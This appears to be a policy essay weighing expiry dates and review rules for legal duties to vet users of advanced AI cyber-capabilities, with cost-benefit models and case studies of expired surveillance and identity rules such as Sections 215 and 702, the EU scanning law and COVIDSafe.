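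GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An attacker using the public version would face more resistance. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

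A duty written in April for Mythos-level hacking and set to expire after eight months would have ended in December, just as AISI was reporting a much greater danger. This is the strongest evidence against letting the whole legal power lapse on a date chosen in advance. But it doesn't justify still checking people who want only the April capability, since they can now get most of it from an open-weight model.

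### Waiting attackers, cheap systems and accidental lapses

If the expiry date is published, attackers know how long to wait. A ransomware gang that can't get a restricted model this spring may attack the same hospital in the autumn, so the duty prevents harm only if the hospital improves its defences in the meantime. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a hospital can't change in a week the way a ransomware crew can change its tactics, which is a reason for pessimism. Removing the date from the statute would not help much, though, because attackers can also wait for the next open-weight model.

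A short duty may also lead companies to build less private systems. Suppose anonymous credentials cost a company $20 million to set up and $1 million a month to run, while passport uploads cost $4 million to set up and $3 million a month to run. Uploads are cheaper for any duty that lasts less than eight months. Lawmakers who chose a short duty to protect privacy could therefore push companies towards the method that collects more data. They could reduce this problem by requiring the more private method or helping to pay for it.

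A useful duty may also expire because nobody renews it in time. Winter and Bullock point out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and they use the figure to show that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad law once it had passed one. For the same reason, Congress may fail to renew a duty that has a sunset clause, even if most members support it.

### Does an end date make a bad law easier to pass?

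Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) examines how an expiry date shifts the burden of winning a new vote from a law's opponents to its supporters. Instead of opponents having to get a repeal past every committee or chamber that can block a bill, supporters have to get a renewal past them. Gersen favours temporary laws as the usual response to newly recognised risks, partly because lawmakers can learn more before they vote again.

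But an end date also makes the duties easier to pass in the first place. A senator who would never support permanent ID checks for chatbots might accept two years of them. By the renewal vote, companies will have paid for the equipment, users will be used to the checks, and verification firms will have contracts they want to keep, all of which can make the duties harder to end.

An end date can increase the expected harm from a duty that does more harm than good, because it can make the duty more likely to pass. Suppose a permanent version has a 20% chance of passing, while a two-year version has a 60% chance and lawmakers renew it three times out of four. Over the next ten years, the permanent version would be in force for an expected two years and the temporary one for about 3.7. With these odds of passing, the end date would reduce the expected harm only if lawmakers renewed the duty less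 than about 40% of the time.

One objection to end dates is that they help pass duties that are later renewed. This deserves weight because legislatures have often renewed surveillance powers. The objection is strongest against broad duties, such as ID checks for every chatbot user, which have little chance of passing as permanent laws. It is weaker when a bill would pass anyway, because a sunset clause can then only shorten the duty. Lawmakers should therefore decide whether a duty is justified for its first term before they consider when it should end.

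### How long would a duty be worth its cost?

A simple model combines several of these arguments. Suppose a duty to vet users of a new hacking capability prevents harm worth 10 units in its first month. The benefit falls evenly to zero over ten months as open-weight models catch up. The expense of running the duty and the burden on legitimate users together come to 3 units a month. After *t* months, the monthly benefit is 10 − *t* and the net gain is 7 − *t*.

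The duty stops producing a net gain at month 7. Its total net gain by then is 24.5 units, the area of a triangle 7 months wide and 7 units high. Lawmakers should therefore start the duty only if setting it up costs less than 24.5 units. If they leave it in force after month 7, the total falls to 20 by month 10 and then by 3 units every month. It reaches zero before month 17, even if set-up was free.

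Set-up costs should include the harm to privacy from the first round of checks, because thieves can still use a stolen passport scan after the law expires. The benefit should include only what the law adds to the companies' own efforts. If OpenAI and Anthropic would vet these users anyway, a legal duty might add much less than 10.

With the same starting benefit and monthly cost, the length of the lag changes the answer in proportion.

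| Months until open-weight models catch up | Month when the duty stops paying | Highest set-up cost worth paying | Month when a permanent duty has lost all its gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 16.7 |
| 24 | 16.8 | 58.8 | 40.0 |

For the lags Epoch AI and AISI have measured recently, the duty stops being worthwhile within about five months. Few legislatures could pass a law, let alone review one, in that time. The 24-month row might apply to biology if countries kept dangerous weights private.

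The result is even more sensitive to how many attackers wait. If 60% of the blocked attacks happen later instead, the starting benefit is 4 rather than 10. With a ten-month lag, the duty's benefit falls below its running cost after two and a half months, and the duty justifies a set-up cost of no more than 1.25.

Now suppose that a new model appears every four months and restores the benefit to 10. With a ten-month lag, the benefit falls only to 6 before the next release, so it always exceeds the duty's cost of 3. It averages 8, for a net gain of 5 units a month. With a four-month lag, the benefit reaches zero just as the next model arrives. The cost exceeds the benefit for the last 1.2 months of each cycle, but the total loss in that period is only 1.8 units, so suspending the duty makes sense only if stopping and restarting it costs less than that.

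This argument for a permanent duty assumes that every release is equally dangerous. If each later model restored the benefit to only 5, perhaps because defenders had used earlier models to fix their systems, a duty with a ten-month lag would only just have made up for its burden by the next release. If each restored it to 2, the duty would never make up for its burden. The duty also has to move to the new capability with each release. People who want only last year's capability should no longer be checked, or the burden will grow with each model while the benefit does not.

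In the model, an accidental lapse does more damage per month than a duty that stays after it has become useless. In the version with a ten-month lag and regular releases, a three-month lapse that begins just after a new release loses 16.5 units. A useless duty loses 3 units a month, so it would take five and a half months to do the same damage. But lawmakers are more likely to notice a lapse quickly, while a useless duty could run for ten years and lose 360 units.

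### Preparing powers without using them

A duty is most useful in the first months after a new model appears, when a legislature is usually still debating it. In the first example, with its ten-month lag, the duty's maximum gain would fall from 24.5 to 8 if lawmakers took three months to impose it, and to 0.5 if they took six. A temporary law passed in response to each new model would often arrive too late to be useful.

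Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the capacity to regulate advanced AI before they decide whether to use it. Governments would hire experts, test models, and require companies to report on risks. An earlier US proposal would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. They do not discuss ID checks, but a government could apply the same approach to them by agreeing on technical standards and testing anonymous credentials without making anyone show a passport.

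Suppose setting up a duty from nothing costs 30 units. With a ten-month lag, the duty isn't worth starting, because its benefit is at most 24.5 units. If preparation costs 0.5 units a month and cuts the set-up cost to 10, the duty yields a net gain of 14.5 units when a danger appears, before subtracting the cost of preparation. Preparation is worthwhile if the danger appears within 29 months.

Kapoor and Narayanan would probably spend the money on defence instead. They argue that restricting access might help in the short run, but that funding security at schools, hospitals and power grids helps wherever an attack comes from. A government can do both, and a delay is more useful if defenders use it to improve security. But if a government can afford only one, better security has the advantage of still working after open-weight models catch up.

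Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a government with a new power may be too quick to use it. They rely on oversight by elected officials to prevent premature or unwise regulation. They also leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, because a government could abuse them, for example to punish political enemies. A standby power to order ID checks would be closer to those powers than to a reporting rule, and elected officials might find it hard to oversee. More than a month after the June order against Anthropic ended, senators were still asking what the criteria were for such restrictions. Oversight would be easier if the law that created the standby power stated what would trigger it and when each use would end.

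## How have expiry dates on earlier surveillance and identity rules worked?

In the six cases below, lawmakers and officials usually renewed surveillance and identity rules that were due to expire, often with little evidence about whether the rules worked. Some rules lapsed because of an unrelated dispute, and one because a single senator objected. A lapse didn't always stop data collection. The US government can keep collecting communications under Section 702, a foreign-intelligence law, until March 2027, nine months after Congress let the law expire. Australia's COVIDSafe contact-tracing app ended most cleanly, because its law required the government to delete the data as well as stop collecting it.

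### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to order a company to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or foreign-intelligence investigation. Previously, the FBI could demand business records in such cases only from transport carriers, hotels, storage companies and car-rental firms, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021).

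Section 215 was due to expire on 31 December 2005. Liu lists eight laws that moved the date, four of them by about three months or less.

Many of the lawmakers who voted for the early renewals were badly informed. In May 2006 the court secretly accepted that Section 215 allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Congress extended the section four times between December 2009 and May 2011, before the public knew about the bulk collection. Officials prepared a classified description for members of Congress, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, so some representatives voted for renewal without knowing the section's most important use.

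Edward Snowden revealed the phone records programme in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the investigation.

At the next deadline, supporters could not get a simple renewal through Congress, and Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection and restored a narrower power until December 2019. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request those linked to a particular number or other search term. The deadline helped because opponents could refuse to renew the section unless it was changed. But earlier deadlines had not ended bulk collection, and most of Congress and the public learned what was being renewed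 only through a leak.

The narrower programme did little better. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) summarises the board's study of the programme from 2015 to 2019, when the NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from the records. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 over compliance problems.

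The study came out less than three weeks before the final expiry date, 15 March 2020, but it wasn't the reason Section 215 lapsed. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the House passed a bill to extend Section 215 for three more years without committee markup or floor amendments. The Senate passed a different version in May, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. Most members of both chambers had voted to keep Section 215 in some form.

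Investigators may still use the lapsed power in investigations that began before 15 March 2020 and for possible offences committed before then. In new cases they can again obtain only the four kinds of business record.

### Section 702 and its expiry in June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, obliges US communications companies to help intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Once a year, the surveillance court approves a certification that includes the rules for choosing targets and searching the results, and the agencies do not need a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages that targets send to Americans, and the FBI can search for Americans' messages without a warrant.

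Congress renewed Section 702 for several years in both 2012 and 2018. In 2012 the Senate rejected an amendment requiring officials to report whether anyone had estimated how many Americans' communications the agencies had collected. By April 2024 members knew much more, because the court and the oversight board had documented improper FBI searches. A House amendment to require a warrant failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law and renewed the section for only two years.

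FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which intelligence officials described as a slight increase. The 2024 law doesn't explain the whole fall, since the number had already dropped to 57,094 in 2023. The approaching expiry date may have encouraged the FBI to tighten its own rules before Congress voted, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the fall was due to that and how much to pressure from the court.

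The next deadline was 20 April 2026. House leaders failed to pass first a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress instead extended the law to 30 April. Hours before that deadline, it passed a second short extension, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

On 11 June the House failed to pass a third extension of Section 702 and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Republicans were already divided over warrants. Democrats then turned against renewal because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* explains. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, partly because of an appointment unrelated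 to how well the law had worked.

Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) continued after the section's repeal. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a transition rule that keeps existing court authorisations, and the orders companies receive under them, in force until the authorisations expire. The companies also keep their protection from lawsuits. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue for about nine months after the repeal. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, points to a precedent from 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under an expired predecessor of Section 702 and the court ruled that the order was still valid.

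A government that obtains a one-year certification just before the law expires can therefore continue surveillance for almost a year afterward. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since agencies would otherwise lose track of targets as soon as Congress missed a deadline. But it also removes much of the pressure on Congress to meet the deadline. If Congress does nothing before March 2027, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

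In November, intelligence officials and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it to the annual defence bill without a proper debate. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include it. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to act before the newly elected Congress took office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

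### The EU's temporary law on scanning messages

The EU's law on scanning messages allowed companies to scan but did not require them to. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging apps and webmail, which made it legally risky for companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Facebook stopped much of its scanning in Europe. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, said that reports connected to the EU fell by 58% over 18 weeks. Most of the reports had therefore depended on scanning, but the figure does not measure how many of the missing ones would have helped the police find a victim.

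In July 2021 the EU passed an exception to the privacy rules that let companies scan voluntarily while lawmakers negotiated a permanent law. The exception was due to end on 3 August 2024. In return, companies had to publish yearly figures on what they found and how often their software was wrong, and member states had to collect statistics on reports, victims and convictions.

The European Commission published its evaluation of the law on 19 December 2023, too late to inform its proposal for an extension, which it had published on 30 November. Companies had counted in different ways, and many member states had sent incomplete figures or none. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to say definitively whether the law was proportionate, though it saw no indication that it wasn't. Parliament and the member states then extended the law to 3 April 2026. Missing data did not count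 against renewal, so companies and governments lost nothing by supplying poor figures.

There was still no permanent law in April 2026, and this time the exception expired. By late June national governments were trying to bring it back, which could backfire, according to Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). In July Parliament agreed to use an urgent procedure (Lekander, *EU now one step away from reviving private message scanning rules*, 2026). It then voted to leave out end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and the recipient can read (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026).

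The EU revived the law on 23 July with that exemption, as CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported. It now expires on 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. If the law lasts until then, an exception meant for three years will have been available for more than six, apart from a gap of about 16 weeks. One lasting effect of the gap was that the law came back narrower.

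AI companies could continue monitoring after a legal duty to do so expired, because a company usually needs no special permission to monitor its own chatbot. When the EU's exception lapsed, by contrast, companies lost a legal basis for scanning they wanted to do.

### Orders to identify property buyers

Someone who buys a house through a shell company, a firm with no real business, can keep their name off the public record. If they also pay without a mortgage, no bank checks where the money came from. In January 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, ordered title insurers to identify the people behind such purchases in Manhattan and Miami-Dade County. Title insurers protect buyers against defects in a property's ownership, so they are involved in most sales.

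The law limits each geographic targeting order to 180 days. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order* (2025) states that the agency's director must find reasonable grounds for concluding that extra reporting is necessary before issuing one. When an order expires, FinCEN can issue another without a vote in Congress. It did so for ten years, which would take about 20 orders, and added more cities and counties.

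The orders were time-limited, but they required insurers to keep their records for five years after an order and any renewals had ended. Under that wording, an insurer might have to keep a copy of a passport from 2016 until 2031.

FinCEN had some evidence for its early renewals. In 2017 it said that about 30% of the reported purchases involved someone a bank or other institution had already named in a suspicious activity report. This suggests the orders covered the right kind of sale, but it doesn't show whether they stopped any money laundering. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that FinCEN lacked adequate procedures for carrying out and evaluating the orders. FinCEN waited more than three years to begin examining whether insurers were complying, and by then it had renewed the orders several times.

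Researchers disagreed about the orders' effect. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala estimated in 2018 that all-cash purchases by companies had fallen by about 70% in the affected areas. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used millions of sales from 2014 to 2019 to compare changes in company cash purchases in counties as FinCEN added them with changes in places not yet covered. They found no overall effect and little sign that buyers had switched to other kinds of purchase. Their explanation is that nobody visibly enforced the orders or verified the names buyers gave.

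The later study covers more places and years, so its result deserves more weight. However, it measures all cash purchases by companies, many of which are legal. If criminals made 2% of these purchases and the orders deterred all of the criminal ones, the total would fall by only 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary market changes.

In August 2024 FinCEN issued a permanent rule to replace its temporary orders. The orders had covered only selected areas and, in most of them, only homes above a minimum price. The permanent rule covered homes at any price across the whole country, including those bought by trusts. FinCEN postponed the rule's start to 1 March 2026 and renewed the orders one last time to fill the gap.

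A federal judge in Texas struck down the permanent rule on 19 March 2026, 18 days after it took effect. The law allows FinCEN to require reports of suspicious transactions, and the judge held that FinCEN had not explained why every such purchase without a mortgage was suspicious, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. The law firm Davis Polk noted that a federal court in Florida had reached the opposite conclusion in February. FinCEN appealed the Texas ruling on 11 May. Nobody has to file reports under the rule while that ruling stands, according to FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Newsroom*.

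FinCEN issued the temporary orders under a separate power with a 180-day limit. It lost in Texas after using other parts of the law to impose a duty with no end date, so the ruling doesn't show that the temporary orders were unlawful.

### The chemical-security programme

Of the six cases, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards most resemble a trusted-access programme for AI. Under these US rules, sites that held dangerous chemicals had to assess their security and follow a government-approved plan. The riskiest sites also had to submit the names of people with access to sensitive areas, and the government checked those names against its terrorist watchlist.

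Congress created the programme in October 2006 with a three-year limit, then kept it going mainly through annual spending laws. A 2013 GAO audit estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review the security plans they had already received. In 2014 Congress gave the programme a four-year term and a faster way to approve some plans, so this renewal did respond to evidence. Later extensions moved the end date to 27 July 2023.

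On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for about two years. Senate leaders had little time before the summer recess and tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, and the programme lapsed.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect about 3,200 sites or enforce their security plans. It had been making about 160 inspections a month and had found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. It also had to stop checking names against the watchlist. Sites had been submitting about 300 names a day. These figures don't measure how many attacks the checks had prevented.

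Companies could keep their fences, cameras and criminal-record checks, but they could not replace the watchlist check because private employers do not have access to the government's list. If AI rules lapsed, OpenAI and Anthropic could similarly continue to ask for passports, but any required checks that relied on government records would be harder for them to continue alone.

Congress had still not restored the programme two years after it lapsed. By contrast, it revived a 2015 law on sharing cyberattack information about six weeks after that law lapsed in September 2025. Lawmakers may therefore notice a lapse immediately and still not reverse it for years.

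### Australia's COVIDSafe app

Australia launched the COVIDSafe app in April 2020 to help health officials find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Users registered a name or pseudonym, phone number, age range and postcode. Phones running the app exchanged coded messages over Bluetooth and deleted each record after 21 days. Users who tested positive could choose to upload their recent contacts to a national database.

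In May 2020, Australia's Parliament passed a law governing COVIDSafe, the country's contact-tracing app. The law made it a crime to force anyone to use the app, or to use its data for ordinary police investigations and most other purposes unrelated to contact tracing. The health minister and the privacy commissioner each had to report on the app every six months.

The law set no calendar date for the app to end. Instead, the health minister had to end the scheme once satisfied that the app was no longer needed to control COVID-19, or no longer likely to be effective. The minister first had to consult medical advisers or consider their recommendation. After the chosen day:

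1. The government could not collect any more data through the app or offer it for download.
2. It had to delete everything in the national database as soon as reasonably practicable, and tell users that they should delete the app.
3. The special privacy law remained in force for another 90 days and then repealed itself.

The privacy safeguards outlasted the duty, so they protected users while the government was closing the system. If both had expired on the same day, officials would have held the remaining data without the special protections.

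Early evidence suggested that the app did not work. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Public Health*, Florian Vogt and colleagues studied 619 people with COVID-19 in New South Wales between May and November 2020. Only 137 had used the app. Human contact tracers identified more than 25,000 close contacts, and the app found 17 that the tracers had missed. Low infection rates in those months limited what any app could find, but the tracers faced the same conditions.

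COVIDSafe nevertheless continued until 16 August 2022. Australia had elected a new government in May, and its health minister, Mark Butler, announced the app's closure. He said that it had cost more than A$21 million and found only two people with COVID-19 whom contact tracers had not found by other means. The law's test depended on the minister's judgement, and the government that launched the app had a reason not to declare it a failure. A fixed expiry date would have forced an earlier decision, though the old government might have extended the app's use.

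Australia banned the use of COVIDSafe data for purposes other than contact tracing. In November 2020 the country's intelligence watchdog reported that agencies had incidentally collected some of the data, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. In Western Australia, police obtained data from a separate state check-in app for criminal investigations, although people had checked in at shops and restaurants on the understanding that the data was for contact tracing. The state parliament banned this police use in June 2021.

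### How carefully do lawmakers debate renewals?

In most of these cases, the evidence was poor, or it was good but did not decide the outcome. Legal scholars have found similar problems in counter-terrorism laws, where sunset clauses became common after 2001.

Emily Berman's *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) argued that the Patriot Act's expiry dates had not produced the serious reconsideration that supporters promised. Reconsideration is difficult partly because the agencies asking for renewal control most of the information about how they use their powers. Members of Congress also have more to fear from a terrorist attack after they end a power than from complaints after they renew it. The best counterexample from the Patriot Act came after Berman's paper, when Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, but that reform followed Snowden's leaks.

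John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) compared the United States, Britain and Canada and found a more mixed record. Britain's Parliament had to vote every year on whether to renew control orders, which could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day. It renewed them each year until it replaced them in 2011. House of Commons rules normally allow 90 minutes for such a debate, and members could accept or reject the renewal but not amend the law, so the annual votes gave them little say over its content.

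Canada let two counter-terrorism powers expire. Its 2001 Anti-terrorism Act included powers to arrest people preventively and to question witnesses before a judge, both with a five-year limit. A parliamentary subcommittee recommended extending them, but in February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against doing so, and they ended. The government had only a minority of seats, so the opposition, which included the party that had introduced the powers, could outvote it. Parliament brought the powers back six years later, in 2013.

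*Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), by Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, argues that an expiry date achieves little unless a well-informed review comes first. Even then, lawmakers can ignore the review. In 2005 an Australian parliamentary committee reviewed the intelligence agency's power to question and detain people and recommended that it continue until November 2011, but Parliament extended it until July 2016.

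These studies cover counterterrorism laws, and voting to end a counterterrorism power is unusually risky for a politician. Requiring ID checks for AI users would directly affect many more voters, which might make renewal debates livelier. But AI companies and security agencies would again hold most of the evidence.

### Patterns in the six cases

| Rule | Time limit | Renewals | Evidence available | Outcome |
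|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | Fixed dates, the first in December 2005 | Eight extensions, one of them a day after a lapse | Main use secret until 2013; critical studies in 2014 and 2020 | Lapsed in March 2020, except for older investigations and offences |
| Section 702 | Fixed dates, at first several years apart | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with short extensions in 2026 | Little on Americans' data in 2012; search figures and critical reports by 2024 | Lapsed in June 2026; collection can continue until March 2027 |
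| EU scanning law | Three years | Extended in 2024; revived in July 2026 after a lapse | Data insufficient for a definitive answer | Due to end in April 2028 |
| US property-buyer orders | 180 days each | About 20 orders in ten years | Weak evaluation and conflicting studies | Permanent rule struck down after 18 days; appeal filed |
| US chemical-security programme | Three years at first | Repeated extensions until 2020 | Audits and inspection results | Lapsed in July 2023; not restored two years later |
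| COVIDSafe | No fixed date; minister had to apply a legal test | None | Very few extra contacts found | Ended in August 2022, with a duty to delete the data |

These cases are well known because something unusual happened to them, so we cannot use them to estimate how often expiry dates work. A rule that expired quietly and was never missed would be less likely to appear here. Counting each deadline separately would not help much, since eight extensions of Section 215 are not independent tests. We also cannot use the table to estimate the probability of renewal, which the previous section's example put at three in four.

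These cases show that frequent deadlines do not always bring frequent scrutiny. The property-buyer orders had the shortest time limit but also the longest unbroken series of renewals, because the agency that wanted the information could renew them itself. Congress had to vote to renew Section 215, but it used short extensions mainly to postpone a decision.

Only the property-buyer orders became a permanent rule, and that rule was much broader than the orders. After ten years of orders, FinCEN could point to working procedures, and insurers already knew how to comply. A temporary ID check on users of one hacking model could likewise provide the equipment and experience for a permanent check on all AI users.

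The chemical-security programme is the clearest accidental lapse, given the vote of 409 to 1. The lapses of Section 702 and the EU scanning law are harder to classify. Most lawmakers probably wanted some version of each law to continue, but they disagreed about how the laws should treat warrants and encrypted messages. Bringing such disputes into the open is part of the purpose of an expiry date, even if the law then lapses for a few months.

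COVIDSafe is the only one of the six that has ended completely. A minister ended it, whereas a court ended South Korea's real-name rule. COVIDSafe was also the easiest to give up, because few people still used the app, no company depended on it for income, and the ministers who closed it had not launched it.

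## What review and expiry rules could work for access to AI?

A workable rule would set an end date for each duty to check or monitor users, and would end it sooner if an open-weight model matched the capability that prompted the duty. Existing laws and bills contain most of the parts of such a rule, but none combines them this way. Each part can fail, often because someone who wants a particular outcome also controls the evidence or the timing.

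### A fixed date or a measurable trigger?

A fixed date is simple to apply, but lawmakers have to guess it in advance. US export controls use fixed dates for category 0Y521, a temporary class for technology that officials want to restrict before agreeing on a permanent rule. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets a one-year limit for each item. BIS can grant up to two one-year extensions if the US government has asked the relevant international group to adopt the same control.

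BIS has already used the category for AI. In January 2020 it restricted exports of software for training neural networks to recognise objects in geospatial images, such as satellite photographs. It renewed the control in 2021 and 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic had disrupted meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls. The notice contained no new evidence that the software was dangerous.

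Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could also use 0Y521 for AI models, once it identified the technical features that concerned it. If it had done so by June, Anthropic would have faced a published control with an end date instead of a private letter. But a year is longer than any of the recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag, and companies cannot use BIS's formal appeals process to challenge a 0Y521 classification.

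A trigger can follow events more closely, but someone has to declare that the event has happened. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that, for most of these systems, the rules would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

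The Commission's proposal concerned when a duty would start, but the same combination of a trigger and a date could determine when one ends. The duty would end early if open-weight models caught up quickly, and on the set date if nobody ever declared that they had.

### One end date for everything, or one for each capability?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models and require independent audits of large developers. Both provisions would end after three years unless Congress reauthorised them. AI companies would want to keep the limit on state regulation and safety campaigners would want to keep the audits, so both groups would have a reason to negotiate a renewal. If the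 negotiations failed, the audits would end even if they had been useful.

Separate end dates avoid that problem but make it important to define what each duty covers. BIS's 2020 control applied only to software with four listed features, including a graphical interface for marking objects in an image. A developer could have escaped the control by leaving out the interface. A duty tied to a named AI model would be just as easy to escape, because a company could release a slightly different model under a new name.

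Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, an emergency order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order says otherwise. This scope would be too broad for an identity check, because a small model trained on Claude's answers may have none of Claude's hacking skill. Lawmakers should instead define the capability by a test, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and apply the identity-check requirement to any closed model that passes.

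The rules also need to stop officials from extending a narrow duty to every chatbot. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) recommends a purpose clause, which states what a law is for and limits later changes to those that serve that purpose. For an identity check, the clause could limit the check to capabilities that substantially increase the risk of attacks on critical networks and that open-weight models do not yet offer.

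Weil and colleagues warn that a threshold can become too broad or too narrow as technology improves. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Officials would have to review that number at least every two years, but they could only raise it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer calculations, officials could not lower the threshold to cover them. Any increase would take at least 180 days to come into force.

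### Who should review the duty?

A review can come too early to judge the rules it covers, as happened with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to assess the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, with broader reviews in 2028, 2029 and 2031. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the first annual review had missed its August 2025 deadline. The Commission finished it on 20 May 2026 and found that it had too little experience to judge the bans, because the rules for enforcing them would not apply until August.

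Lawmakers had been pushing since at least March to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. The review identified the same gap, and lawmakers added the ban that summer. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, complained that lawmakers had rushed the ban through the wrong process when Article 112 already provided a proper one. The complaint is partly fair, but lawmakers have little reason to wait for a review that arrives nine months late. A review of identity checks should have a deadline counted from the day the checks begin, not the day the law passes.

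Reviewers also need access to internal records. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verification organisation and give it unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and anything else it reasonably needed. The organisation would report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. If new information undermined an earlier finding that the developer was managing its risks adequately, the organisation would have seven days to file another report.

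The developer would choose and pay the reviewer, who might avoid harsh findings in the hope of another contract. For an identity-check duty, a public auditor could choose the reviewer and charge the companies a fee. The reviewer would also need evidence from the agency that wanted the duty, since it might know of attacks the companies had missed.

### What would companies have to publish?

Companies should publish the number of checks, refusals, appeals and successful appeals, along with the misuse they found and whether the identity check or the monitoring exposed it. Any of these numbers can be misleading on its own. Suppose a company refuses 1,500 people and receives 300 appeals, of which 150 succeed. It might report 150 errors, but if the people who did not appeal were wrongly refused just as often, the actual total would be 750.

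The reviewer can improve on both figures by re-examining a random sample of the 1,200 refusals that nobody appealed. If 20% of the sampled refusals were wrong, the best estimate would be 240 further errors, or 390 in total. The company should also publish how many test applicants with forged or borrowed documents got through.

Companies will want to hide details that could help attackers. The FRONTIER Act would let them redact published reports for security and other reasons, but they would have to say what kind of information they removed and why. The reviewer should see the full version, or companies could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing figures.

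### What happens if lawmakers do nothing?

A control under 0Y521 ends unless officials renew it or reclassify the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 6 January 2023 as the end date for the control on the image-recognition software. The amendment history in the bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, shows no extension after January 2022.

The EU AI Act's rules, by contrast, stay in force until someone changes them, whatever the reviews find. To remove a use from the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection.

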